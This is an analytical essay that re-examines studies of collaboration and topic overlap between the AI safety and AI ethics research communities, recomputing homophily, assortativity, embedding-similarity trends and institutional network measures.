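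Overall homophily is higher than homophily in either field because a link between the fields counts against both of them but appears only once in the total. Roytburg and Miller do not give the number of links of each type, but their percentages imply the proportions. Out of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 join one of each. Safety homophily is then $469/(469+169)$, or 73.5%, and ethics homophily is $362/(362+169)$, or 68.2%. Overall homophily is $(469+362)/1000$, or 83.1%. The same arithmetic reproduces all ten rows of results, for authors and for papers, to within a tenth of a percentage point.

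This works only if the calculation has just two groups, with no separate group for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which suggests that they counted only links between single-field authors. In that case the figure excludes every link involving the mixed 51%, and the abstract's claim that over 80% of collaborations occur within safety or within ethics is misleading. If mixed authors had as many links as everyone else and chose co-authors at random, only about 24% of all links would join two single-field authors, and about 20% would join two from the same field.

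But it is hard to see how they could have counted only pure authors, because under their rule a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never write a paper together. Every paper in the corpus matches at least one keyword. If a joint paper matches a safety keyword, the ethics author becomes mixed, and if it matches an ethics keyword, the safety author does. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100% by definition. Since about 17% of the links cross between the fields, Roytburg and Miller must have sorted authors by a looser rule that their article does not describe, perhaps by assigning each mixed author to the nearer field. So the 83.1% either leaves out half of the authors or includes many who did not focus exclusively on either field. The code and filtered data are public, so another researcher could find out which.

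Whichever rule they used, their percentages are enough to compare the result with chance. Safety authors have about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors about 45%. Random mixing would then put $0.55^2 + 0.45^2$, or about 51%, of the links within a field. The assortativity coefficient, which Roytburg and Miller do not report, is

$$r = \frac{0.831 - 0.506}{1 - 0.506} \approx 0.66$$

This is similar to the 0.62 that Newman found for sexual partnerships by race in San Francisco. Newman also calculated a coefficient of 0.59 for American college football, where universities belong to mostly regional groups called conferences and tend to play teams from their own. Teams still play many games outside their conference, so a coefficient of this size indicates strong clustering but not isolation.

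Even 0.66 is probably too high, because researchers' labels come from the same papers as the links between them. For example, in a hypothetical field where nobody considers subject when choosing co-authors, each researcher has three papers, each equally likely to be on safety or ethics, and takes the label of the majority. Two co-authors who share one paper each have a 75% chance of getting that paper's label. They therefore have the same label $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%, of the time.

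Roytburg and Miller tested homophily against two null models and found it far above chance ($p$ well below 0.01), but neither model corrects for this problem. Shuffling labels among authors breaks the link between authors' labels and their papers, so in a case like the imaginary one, the shuffled networks average around 50% instead of 62.5%. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

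The problem mostly doesn't affect the network of papers, because each paper's label depends only on its own keywords. Random mixing would put about 52% of this network's links within a field. The observed share is 71.2%, which gives a coefficient of about 0.40. Researchers who have written one safety paper are more likely than chance to write their next on safety too, but many also write on ethics. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower homophily among papers to a few interdisciplinary authors who connect many papers. That may be part of the explanation, but the way they labelled authors would also make homophily higher among authors than among papers.

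The coefficient of 0.40 gives a lot of weight to prolific authors, because someone with two papers in the corpus creates one link between papers, while someone with thirty creates 435. There is also no benchmark from elsewhere in AI, and researchers on computer vision and on natural language processing, for example, might be just as separate. Still, the coefficient is reasonable evidence that the safety and ethics fields are partly separate.

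### Bridge authors

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5%, about 228 people, were on 88.1%.

They describe this as "extreme fragility" and argue that exchange between the fields depends on a few central individuals. To test this, they removed the best-connected authors in steps and compared the results with both null models:

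| Authors removed | Group | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| 0 | Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | Top 1% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| 50 | Top 5% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | Top 5% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | Top 5% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The most important comparison is with shuffled labels, which shows how concentrated the paths would be between two arbitrary groups in the same network. The figure for the top 1% with shuffled labels is 52.9%, about five points below the real one. For the top 5%, the difference is less than two points. Both differences are statistically significant but small, so most of the concentration would exist between any two groups in this network.

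The difference from the rewired networks is larger, about 20 points for the top 1%. This shows that the whole network relies on its best-connected members more than a random one would, and that this reliance is not specific to the boundary between safety and ethics.

Physics shows a similar pattern. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, used a large archive of physics preprints to calculate how many of each scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through each of their co-authors. On average, 64% ran through a single co-author and 98% through the top ten. This measure ranks each person's own co-authors rather than everyone in the network, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that reliance on a few well-connected people is normal in science and doesn't need a schism to explain it.

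The two fields must still have been connected after 100 removals, since the top 5% were on 81.8% of the shortest paths between them. The top 1%'s share fell to zero almost certainly because Roytburg and Miller picked the top 1% once, at the start, and the first 100 removals took out all of them. The share falls to zero in both null models too. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc mistakenly takes the fall to zero to mean that the two communities would be completely disconnected.

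Roytburg and Miller also write that connectivity falls far faster in the real network than in the null models, but in most of their results it falls more slowly. After 200 removals, the share for the top 5% had fallen by 37 points in the real network, compared with 39 points under shuffled labels and 59 under rewiring. Only the share for the top 1% after 50 removals supports the claim, having fallen by 45 points in the real network and by 39 and 35 points in the null models.

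The study's best-known number appears in the abstract, where Roytburg and Miller write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of all bridging connections. The matching result, 88.1%, is for the top 5% of authors, not papers, and measures their share of shortest paths, not connections. The published abstract still has the original wording. The share also exceeds 85% when the labels are randomly shuffled, at 86.4%.

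The effect of the removals on homophily is better evidence that bridge authors matter. Homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 authors with the most co-authors, to 89.7% after 200 removals and to 90.7% after 400. The assortativity coefficients, calculated from their percentages, are about 0.66, 0.72, 0.79 and 0.81. The best-connected authors therefore have a disproportionate share of the links between the fields. But 200 people are 4% of the network, and without them about one link in ten still connects a safety researcher with an ethics researcher.

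Removing the 400 best-connected papers from the network of papers raised safety homophily from 46.5% to 62.0%. Roytburg and Miller infer that the diversity of safety research is concentrated in a few hub papers. However, their percentages imply that the removals also raised safety's share of the link ends from 39% to 54%. With random mixing, this shift alone would have raised safety homophily from about 25% to 37%, which is most of the observed 15.5-point increase.

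### Distance between the fields

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps it takes to get from one author to another. A direct co-author is one hop away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. The average distances were similar within and between the fields, so they looked at the share of pairs that were connected within a given number of hops:

| Maximum hops | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
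|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five hops, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random. They also find that 16.9% is statistically significantly lower than 19.3%, the average of the two within-field figures.

The within-field average combines very different figures for the two fields. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher were more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers were, both within five hops and within seven. A boundary between safety and ethics cannot explain why ethics researchers are so poorly connected to one another. They may work in smaller teams, or in several groups that rarely write together. By seven hops, the gap between cross-field pairs and the within-field average had shrunk to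 one point and was no longer significant.

The benchmark of 21.5% may also be too high. If the table covers only pure authors, there are about 760,000 pairs of safety authors, 503,000 pairs of ethics authors and 1,237,000 pairs with one author from each field. Of all these pairs, 18.6% are connected within five hops, so shuffling labels among the pure authors alone would give a benchmark of about 18.6%. Roytburg and Miller probably got 21.5% because they shuffled labels across the whole network, which includes mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and better connections. If so, about three of the 4.6 points between 16.9% and 21.5% arise because pure authors are less well connected in general, and less than two points reflect the separation between the fields.

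If the labels are strict, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot share a paper, so they are always at least two hops apart. This could also explain some of the difference within three hops, where cross-field pairs do worst.

### Two labels and more than two camps

A more general objection to the study is that sorting everyone into safety and ethics assumes the division it sets out to measure. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024) that the two opposing camps are a stereotype. People disagree about many separate questions, such as how soon AI will be able to do most economically useful work and whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. Their answers may correlate with the supposed camps, but many people hold combinations that fit neither. There are also other groups, including security professionals, regulators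 and open source developers, and political and demographic identities cut across all of them.

This does not refute the finding of a partial separation, because Bristow and colleagues write about views, while Roytburg and Miller measured who writes with whom. People with a wide range of opinions can still form two clusters of co-authors. Bristow and colleagues also accept that the two communities come from different academic disciplines and have often not interacted substantially.

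The objection is more serious for interpreting the network. With only two labels, any division among the authors either appears as one between safety and ethics or doesn't appear at all. Suppose a network has three groups who never write with one another: engineers who study attacks on models, linguists who study bias in text, and lawyers who study liability. The engineers count as safety researchers, and the linguists and lawyers count as ethics researchers. Homophily is 100%, which looks like a perfect split between two camps, but the labels hide the equally complete split between the linguists and the lawyers. The low connectivity among ethics authors suggests that the real network could have similar hidden divisions.

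One way to check would be to find clusters from the co-authorship links alone, and then see which subjects each cluster works on. Two large clusters that matched safety and ethics would make the two-camp picture much more convincing. If the network instead split into eight clusters, by conference or technical speciality, the divide between safety and ethics might be a by-product of ordinary specialisation.

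Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that other categories could give different numbers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) also assume two fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, and they list this among the limitations of their comparison. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", an emerging label for work that brings social science into AI safety, because they found it unclear what the term covers in practice. The exclusion is understandable, but it removes some of the research most likely to connect the fields.

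Roytburg and Miller also note that co-authorship is only one kind of contact. Researchers can read, cite and argue with people they never write with, so separation in co-authorship does not show that ideas don't spread between the fields.

The study also cannot show whether the separation is growing or shrinking, because Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into a single network. The number of papers in their corpus rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so the network mostly reflects recent work, but a link from 2020 counts the same as one from 2025. Newman limited his networks to five years because people enter and leave a field and its habits change. The safety and ethics fields grew so quickly that even five years would probably be too long.

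Roytburg and Miller included only authors with at least two papers. This excluded 78% of authors, including many who published their first paper in 2024 or 2025. They accept that their results may not represent newcomers well. If AI safety has broadened mainly by attracting new people, those people are the most likely to be missing from the data.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two fields year by year and found that the texts of their papers were becoming more similar. But researchers can study the same subjects without writing papers together.

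## Change over time in what safety and ethics papers discuss

The evidence that safety and ethics papers are becoming more alike comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh released in March 2026 and revised that October. The revision covers 3,555 papers and the March version 3,550. In the March version, the 1,770 ethics papers are all those published at FAccT and AIES since 2018. Of the 1,780 safety papers, 383 come from their earlier review and 1,397 from a list of 35 organisations and some individual authors. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the RAND Corporation and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

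The ethics half of the corpus contains whatever two conferences accepted, while the safety half depends on which organisations Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed and which papers they judged to be about safety. Some of those judgements are surprising. Their example of research on malicious deepfakes is *Consistency Models*, a 2023 paper about generating images in fewer steps. Their example for inflated benchmarks is a paper on testing how well models handle very long documents. They picked the examples at random from the annotated papers, so the safety half probably contains a fair amount of general machine learning research.

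### From a sentence vector to a yearly average

To compare the two halves, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used Sentence-BERT to turn each paper's text into a vector, as Kirchner and colleagues did with SPECTER. The similarity of two papers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, the bottom of the fraction is 1, so the cosine is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results.

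Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh plotted three averages for each year. The first is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of an ethics paper and a safety paper from that year. The second compares that year's safety papers with the average vector of the ethics corpus from all years. The third compares that year's ethics papers with the average vector of the safety corpus from all years. Because the two corpus vectors stay fixed, the second and third averages can help show which field has moved.

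A made-up example with two dimensions shows how. Suppose the first number in each vector reflects how much an abstract is about people and institutions, and the second how much it is about algorithms. (Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and few of them have such a clear meaning.) In 2019 there are two ethics papers, at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two safety papers, both at (0, 1). In 2024 the new ethics papers have the same vectors as the 2019 ones. One of the new safety papers is also at (0, 1), but the other, about how hospital staff use a diagnostic system, is at (0.6, 0.8).

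The four cosines in 2019 are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.30. In 2024 they are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.96, which average 0.54. The comparisons with the corpus averages show that only the safety papers have moved:

| Average cosine in the example | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of one ethics and one safety paper | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Safety papers with the ethics average | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Ethics papers with the safety average | 0.44 | 0.44 |

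Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics papers grew more similar over the years, and that safety papers moved towards the ethics average more than ethics papers moved towards the safety average. They infer that the fields may be converging in meaning and that safety may be becoming more like ethics.

In their commentary, they describe the direction of the trend but don't quantify it. They also give it little weight. The October revision puts the graph in the supplement, among figures that they say helped them build their categories but were too coarse for detailed analysis.

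The trend is also problematic as evidence of pluralism, because a field can move closer to another while becoming less diverse itself. Suppose all ethics papers are at (1, 0) and there are two safety papers, at (0, 1) and (0.96, 0.28). Their cosines with the ethics papers are 0 and 0.96, an average of 0.48. A few years later, both new safety papers are at (0.6, 0.8), and the average is 0.60. Safety now looks closer to ethics, but only because its two papers used to be very different and are now identical. Their average direction has not changed.

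This happens because, for vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the dot product of the two fields' average vectors:

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_i \cdot s_j = \bar{e} \cdot \bar{s}$$

Here $e_i$ and $s_j$ are the vectors of the $n$ ethics and $m$ safety papers, and $\bar{e}$ and $\bar{s}$ are their averages. An average vector is longer when a field's papers point in more similar directions, so the product can rise just because papers within a field become more alike. Testing whether safety has become more diverse would require the average cosine between pairs of *safety* papers for each year. If that average fell while similarity to ethics rose, the evidence that safety has broadened would be much stronger.

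### Could something else explain the trend?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves raise the alternative explanation that generative AI tools may recently have made scientific writing more uniform. Several large studies make this plausible. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) analysed more than 600,000 abstracts of preprints in computer science, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. Trends in vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure shifted after 2022, and abstracts in all the fields increasingly used longer words and scored as harder to read. If safety and ethics abstracts both changed in this way, their vectors might move closer together even if their subjects stayed the same.

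Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, measured resemblance more directly. They compared more than 26,000 full papers from eight fields with a fixed number of papers from the preceding five years, so that growth in the literature would not by itself produce more matches. The average share of a paper's text that closely resembled recent work rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. In machine learning, the share nearly tripled even after they filtered out generic passages.

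However, Doron-Arad and Mossel's results also suggest limits to this explanation, and they do not claim to have established the cause. The best-fitting start of the rise was 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers looked for matches within a field, and found almost no resemblance when they compared papers with older work on a different topic. Even in 2025 the matching passages were a small part of the text, so it is unclear how much they would affect the average cosine between two whole fields.

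It is also unclear whether AI-assisted writing makes abstracts more similar. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) paired each computer science abstract with its most similar peer. By September 2024, language models had modified an estimated 23.0% of sentences in the half of abstracts closest to their peers, and 18.7% in the other half. The models may have made the abstracts similar, or researchers in crowded subfields, who would write similar abstracts anyway, may use the models more.

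More uniform prose does not easily explain why the movement was one-sided. If researchers in both fields adopted the same style at the same rate, both sets of papers would probably have moved.

LLM writing tools could explain a one-sided shift only if safety researchers use them more than ethics researchers do, or if the tools' style was already closer to ethics prose. Uneven adoption is possible. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that authors who used GPT moved markedly towards its style after ChatGPT's release, while the writing of those who did not use it was more stable. Knowing when the convergence happened would help to settle this, since ChatGPT can't have caused any of it before late 2022.

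Another possibility is that both fields turned to the same subject, language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted the papers at five large AI conferences whose extracted keywords included "language model". It found fewer than 340 a year up to 2022, under 4% of each year's papers, and 3,720 in 2025, about 19%. Using a looser definition, *LLLMs* (2025) found that 75% of papers at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, were related to large language models by late 2024. About a third of the language-model papers it classified dealt with the models' limitations, which interest both safety and ethics researchers.

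This could move safety papers closer to ethics papers without the reverse happening. Much older safety research trained agents by trial and error in simulated environments, and its abstracts often mention states, actions and rewards. A safety researcher who switches to chatbots starts writing about users, language and harmful content, which were already common subjects at FAccT and AIES. An ethics researcher who makes the same switch doesn't necessarily get closer to the safety average, because that average still includes the older work on simulated agents and noisy labels. Safety research would have changed, but that would not mean safety researchers had adopted the concerns of ethics researchers.

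Computer vision shows how easily a shared technology can bring fields together. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, the vision conference CVPR had no papers on large language models before 2020, but these models are now among its ten most common topics over the whole period. Vision and language researchers began using some of the same models, with no earlier dispute between them to resolve.

The most serious problem may be that the safety corpus draws on different sources over time, while the ethics papers come from the same two conferences throughout. The database search behind the earlier review, which found a lot of robustness research, ended in November 2023. Later safety papers come from the listed organisations and individuals, several of whom work on policy.

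Suppose that robustness papers have an average cosine similarity of 0.3 to the ethics average, and governance papers 0.6. If governance papers rise from 10% to 30% of the safety corpus, the overall average rises from 0.33 to 0.39, although neither kind of paper has changed. The ethics papers would not move, so this explanation fits a one-sided trend well.

Whether such a shift is misleading depends on its cause. If robustness papers became rarer in the corpus because the database search ended, the trend is an artefact. If governance papers became more common because new institutes opened, such as the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, the trend is the broadening that defenders of the field describe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could separate these explanations by recalculating the trend first for only the organisations that published throughout the period, then with the newer ones added.

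Finally, the study has no comparison with general machine learning papers. In a hypothetical test, the average cosine between safety papers and the ethics average rises from 0.30 to 0.40, while the figure for ordinary machine learning papers rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The change specific to safety is then

$$(0.40 - 0.30) - (0.33 - 0.25) = 0.02$$

and four fifths of the apparent convergence is something that happened across machine learning. Without this comparison, the trend is compatible with a broader safety field but is weak evidence for one.

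### Shared and separate subjects

The categories assigned to the papers give a more detailed picture. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a separate scheme for each field, with 60 specific risks and 79 ways of reducing them for ethics, and 56 risks and 70 ways of reducing them for safety. The ethics risks are grouped under headings from an existing taxonomy of harms from language models, and most of the safety headings come from the earlier review. One of the two authors then labelled the papers based on their titles and abstracts. Papers could receive labels from either scheme, and an ethics paper with a safety label, or a safety paper with an ethics label, counted as overlap.

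The fields differ most in how much attention they give to bias. The label "bias in automated decision-making" appears 843 times, far more often than any other risk. Ethics papers are also almost the only ones to discuss injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of recourse, meaning that people cannot contest or change a decision an algorithm has made about them. The fields also differ in method. In the ethics scheme, 290 labels are for designing systems together with the people they affect, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this approach almost entirely absent from safety research.

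Distinctive subjects on the safety side include reward tampering, in which someone interferes with the signal that an agent learns from, and mesa-optimization, in which a trained system develops and pursues its own goals. These are well-known concerns in the tradition of Bostrom and Yudkowsky but are rare in the corpus, with 3 and 14 labels respectively. Other typical safety concerns are more common, including a system's pursuit of instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources that would help with almost any aim (120 labels), and reward hacking (97). The label "suboptimal modeling choices", which could describe a problem in almost any machine learning paper, appears 282 times.

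The fields overlap on interpretability, benchmarks, governance, misuse and distribution shift, which occurs when a system meets data unlike the data it was trained on. Several labels in the two schemes form near pairs:

| Subject | Label in the ethics scheme | Uses | Label in the safety scheme | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Missing or unhelpful explanations | 152 | Lack of interpretability | 132 |
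| Benchmarks | Unreliability of AI benchmarks | 46 | Benchmark inflation and reproduction crises | 123 |
| Distribution shift | Fairness reversal under distribution shifts | 30 | Data distribution shifts | 119 |
| Misuse | Jailbreaking and cyberattacks | 7 | Jailbreaking | 82 |
| Governance | External and internal audits | 153 | Risk assessments and audits | 150 |
| Human values | Eliciting preferences and values | 114 | Learning human values through reward models | 122 |

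Researchers often approach these shared subjects with different aims, so two papers on the same subject can have little relevance to each other. Ethics researchers typically want explanations that help a person understand or challenge a decision, such as a refused loan. Safety researchers are more likely to examine a model's internal workings to monitor or control it. On governance, ethics papers emphasise liability and accountability, while safety papers emphasise technical reliability.

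The near pairs also make the overlap hard to measure. An annotator labeling an ethics paper about jailbreaking can choose "jailbreaking and cyberattacks" from the ethics scheme, which counts as no overlap, or "jailbreaking" from the safety scheme, which counts as overlap. There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how often a second would have chosen differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that misuse is a growing concern in both fields, but the counts cover the whole period, so they don't show whether the overlap as a whole has grown.

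### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers can respond to the tension between AI safety and AI ethics. In radical confrontation, they attack the other field's positions. In disengagement, they work without addressing it. In compartmentalized coexistence, they put both fields' concerns in one paper without examining the disagreements. In critical bridging, they engage with the other field and work on a joint problem.

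These modes are an interpretation, and other researchers might divide the possibilities differently. In the October revision, however, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also tried to count them. A language model read each paper, in full where possible, and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it integrates the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high:

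| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The high rate of disengagement is partly a result of strict scoring. A safety paper about fairness gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses the positions of ethics researchers or the relationship between the fields. Most specialised papers in any discipline would probably fail a similar test. The texts can therefore become more similar even when measured disengagement is high, because researchers can take up a subject without discussing the field that usually studies it. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field, mostly in passing.

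The smaller figures are less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 of those it had marked as disengaged. At first they agreed with the model only modestly, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where convinced, so the higher figures do not measure independent agreement. A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out an error rate of 2% or 3% among the disengaged papers. A 3% rate would mean about 100 missed papers, compared with the 163 they found in the three rare modes.

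Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but this difference is based on only roughly 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers. One of the ethics papers argues that worries about losing control of AI are premature, because a system has to work before it can work too well. The corpus leaves out social media and forums, where researchers may be much blunter about each other.

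Papers that engage across the two fields most often discuss whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning or how to elicit people's values, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Some researchers use safety techniques to build in the values of a particular community, while others doubt that contested values can be combined into a single target. None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers work on robustness to attacks and unusual inputs, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. Robustness research makes the safety field look broad in literature reviews, but it seems to bring safety researchers into very little contact with ethics.

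## Institutions and co-authors in 200 widely read safety papers

Social science doctoral students at Columbia University, including Anna Thieser, mapped who wrote 200 well-known safety papers and where those people worked. Their LessWrong post, *What holds AI safety together?*, reports that universities were at the centre of the network. This is some evidence against Transformer's version of the insularity charge, which was that safety researchers had built an ecosystem outside the universities.

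They presented the maps as a draft, asked readers to check the list of papers, and promised a follow-up with updated maps. The follow-up does not seem to have appeared. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, probably the fuller paper, was scheduled for 9 August 2026 at the American Sociological Association's meeting. Its abstract describes a similar network study and studies of safety experiments and job advertisements, but gives no new figures.

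The students wanted to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They started from landmark papers and found others through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They then checked their list against four expert reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the recommendations of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Harvard syllabus by Boaz Barak, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The papers they selected date from 2015 to 2025 and have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

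These figures imply an average of at least nine authors per paper. In Newman's data for 1995 to 1999, computer science preprints averaged 2.2 authors and papers in high-energy physics averaged 9.0, in a field known for its huge collaborations. The comparison is rough because author lists have since grown in many fields. The length of the lists affects several of the students' results.

### How much a shared paper counts

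If every pair of co-authors gets an equal link, a paper with 100 authors adds 4,950 links and a paper with two authors adds one. The students therefore gave each pair on a paper with $n$ authors a link of weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

A paper with two authors links them with weight 1, while a paper with ten authors links each pair with weight $1/\sqrt{9}$, or about 0.33.

The students call this Newman's weighting, but the original formula has no square root. Newman (2001), in *Scientific collaboration networks. II. Shortest paths, weighted networks, and centrality*, used $1/(n-1)$, on the assumption that scientists divide their time equally among their co-authors. Each author's links from one paper then add up to 1, however long the author list. With the square root, they add up to 3 for each author of a ten-author paper, so large teams keep much more of their influence:

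| Authors on the paper | Pairs | Total weight, students' formula | Total weight, Newman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 497 | 50 |

More than 95% of the authors are in a single connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any two of them. For comparison, Newman found that the largest component contained about 93% of authors in biomedicine, 89% in high-energy physics and 57% in computer science, though the computer science database was patchy.

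A component can be large without being dense, so its size doesn't establish the students' inference that the community is densely connected. A hundred people in a single chain form one component with only 99 of the 4,950 possible links. Long author lists also make a large component likely, because one shared author is enough to connect a whole paper. If each author has a 20% chance of having written another paper in the corpus, a two-author paper has a 36% chance of being connected to another, and a ten-author paper has an 89% chance. Searching for more papers by prominent researchers would have raised the connectivity further.

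### Who holds the network together

The students used betweenness centrality to find the people who connect the network. A researcher's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other researchers that run through that person. If several equally short paths join two people, each path counts for a fraction. Suppose two laboratories have four researchers each, and all four in each laboratory have written together. A ninth researcher has written with all eight. There are 16 pairs with one person from each laboratory, and the shortest path between every such pair runs through the ninth researcher. That researcher therefore has a betweenness of 16, and everyone else has 0.

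Authors with several affiliations across the corpus made up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most had changed jobs in mid-career, rather than leaving academia after publishing their first papers as graduate students. The students conclude that a small group of people who move between academia and industry keeps the network connected.

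Ten percent of 1,815 authors is about 181 people. If they are over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness, then at most about 300 authors are above it, which is 17% of the total rather than the expected 25%. This is probably because most authors have a betweenness of zero. Authors with only one paper in the corpus always do, because their co-authors are all directly linked to one another. If more than three quarters of authors have zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and "above the 75th percentile" means everyone with a betweenness above zero.

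The authors above the threshold would then all have at least two papers, and an author with only one paper can't have different affiliations on different papers. Suppose 300 authors have two or more papers, all of them have some betweenness, and 180 of them have changed affiliation. Those 180 would be 60% of the authors above the threshold but only 10% of all authors, even if changing jobs had no effect on anyone's position in the network.

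The students report that the pattern holds at every threshold, but the number of papers a person wrote could still explain part of it, because people with more papers tend to have higher betweenness and more chances to appear under a new affiliation. A fairer test would compare people who moved with people who stayed and wrote the same number of papers. Movers plausibly do connect the sectors, since they bring co-authors from both, but the published percentages don't show how much of their prominence comes from moving.

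### Central universities and inward-looking companies

A second network links institutions. When a paper has $a$ authors from one institution and $b$ from another, their link has weight $\ln(1 + ab)$. The students reason that a collaboration is stronger when it has more points of contact. Five authors from each institution give a weight of about 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3.

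The students ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong links to other well-connected institutions. Elite universities dominated the top of the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower, which the students interpret as a sign of insularity.

The ranking is some evidence that the field's best-known research is not cut off from universities. But universities may be central in most AI research, for reasons unrelated to safety. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) found that Stanford and Tsinghua had the highest eigenvector centrality in a network of research on language models. The ranking is also a poor measure of how often the companies work with outsiders. A company could write half of its papers with small non-profits and still rank low if those partners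 have few other links. The share of each company's papers with at least one outside author would measure this more directly.

The students also report an assortativity coefficient of 0.087 for the institutional network. They don't say which attribute it is based on, but their interpretation makes sense only if the attribute is the type of institution, such as university, company or non-profit. If universities had 60% of the link ends, companies 25% and non-profits 15%, random mixing would put about 44% of links between institutions of the same type, and a coefficient of 0.087 would raise this to about 49%. The coefficient for safety and ethics authors, calculated from Roytburg and Miller's percentages, was about 0.66.

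A coefficient this low fits poorly with the students' description of dense clusters of the same type joined by links between types. The students say this structure would be surprising in a fully unified field, but a field with no sectoral divisions would produce a coefficient near zero.

Both could be true if the clusters appear only in the network of individuals, where the students found academic and company authors in distinct groups. If forty Anthropic employees wrote only with one another, they would form a tight cluster in that network. In the network of institutions, Anthropic is a single point, so their links to one another disappear. The institutional coefficient of 0.087 therefore does not measure the insularity the students attribute to the large companies, and it does not prove that the sectors are thoroughly mixed.

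### The field as a trading zone

The students suggest that AI safety is more a "trading zone" than a unified field, with universities, companies and other institutions exchanging knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while remaining autonomous. Thieser and the sociologist Gil Eyal had already used this idea in a March 2025 talk in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series*. They argued from 168 job postings on 80,000 Hours' careers site that employers wanted people with seemingly opposed qualities, such as academic rigour and industry innovation, and that these tensions were a lasting feature of the field rather than a sign of immaturity.

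The term comes from the historian of science Peter Galison. Thomas Kuhn had described scientific communities as divided by paradigms so different that their members could barely understand one another. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison recalls struggling to reconcile this view with physics, where theorists, experimentalists and instrument makers had their own standards of proof but still worked together. Research on pidgins, the simplified languages people develop to deal with speakers of other languages, suggested an answer. Two groups can exchange something without agreeing on what it means. For example, one person might trade a statuette as a religious object and another accept it as a decoration.

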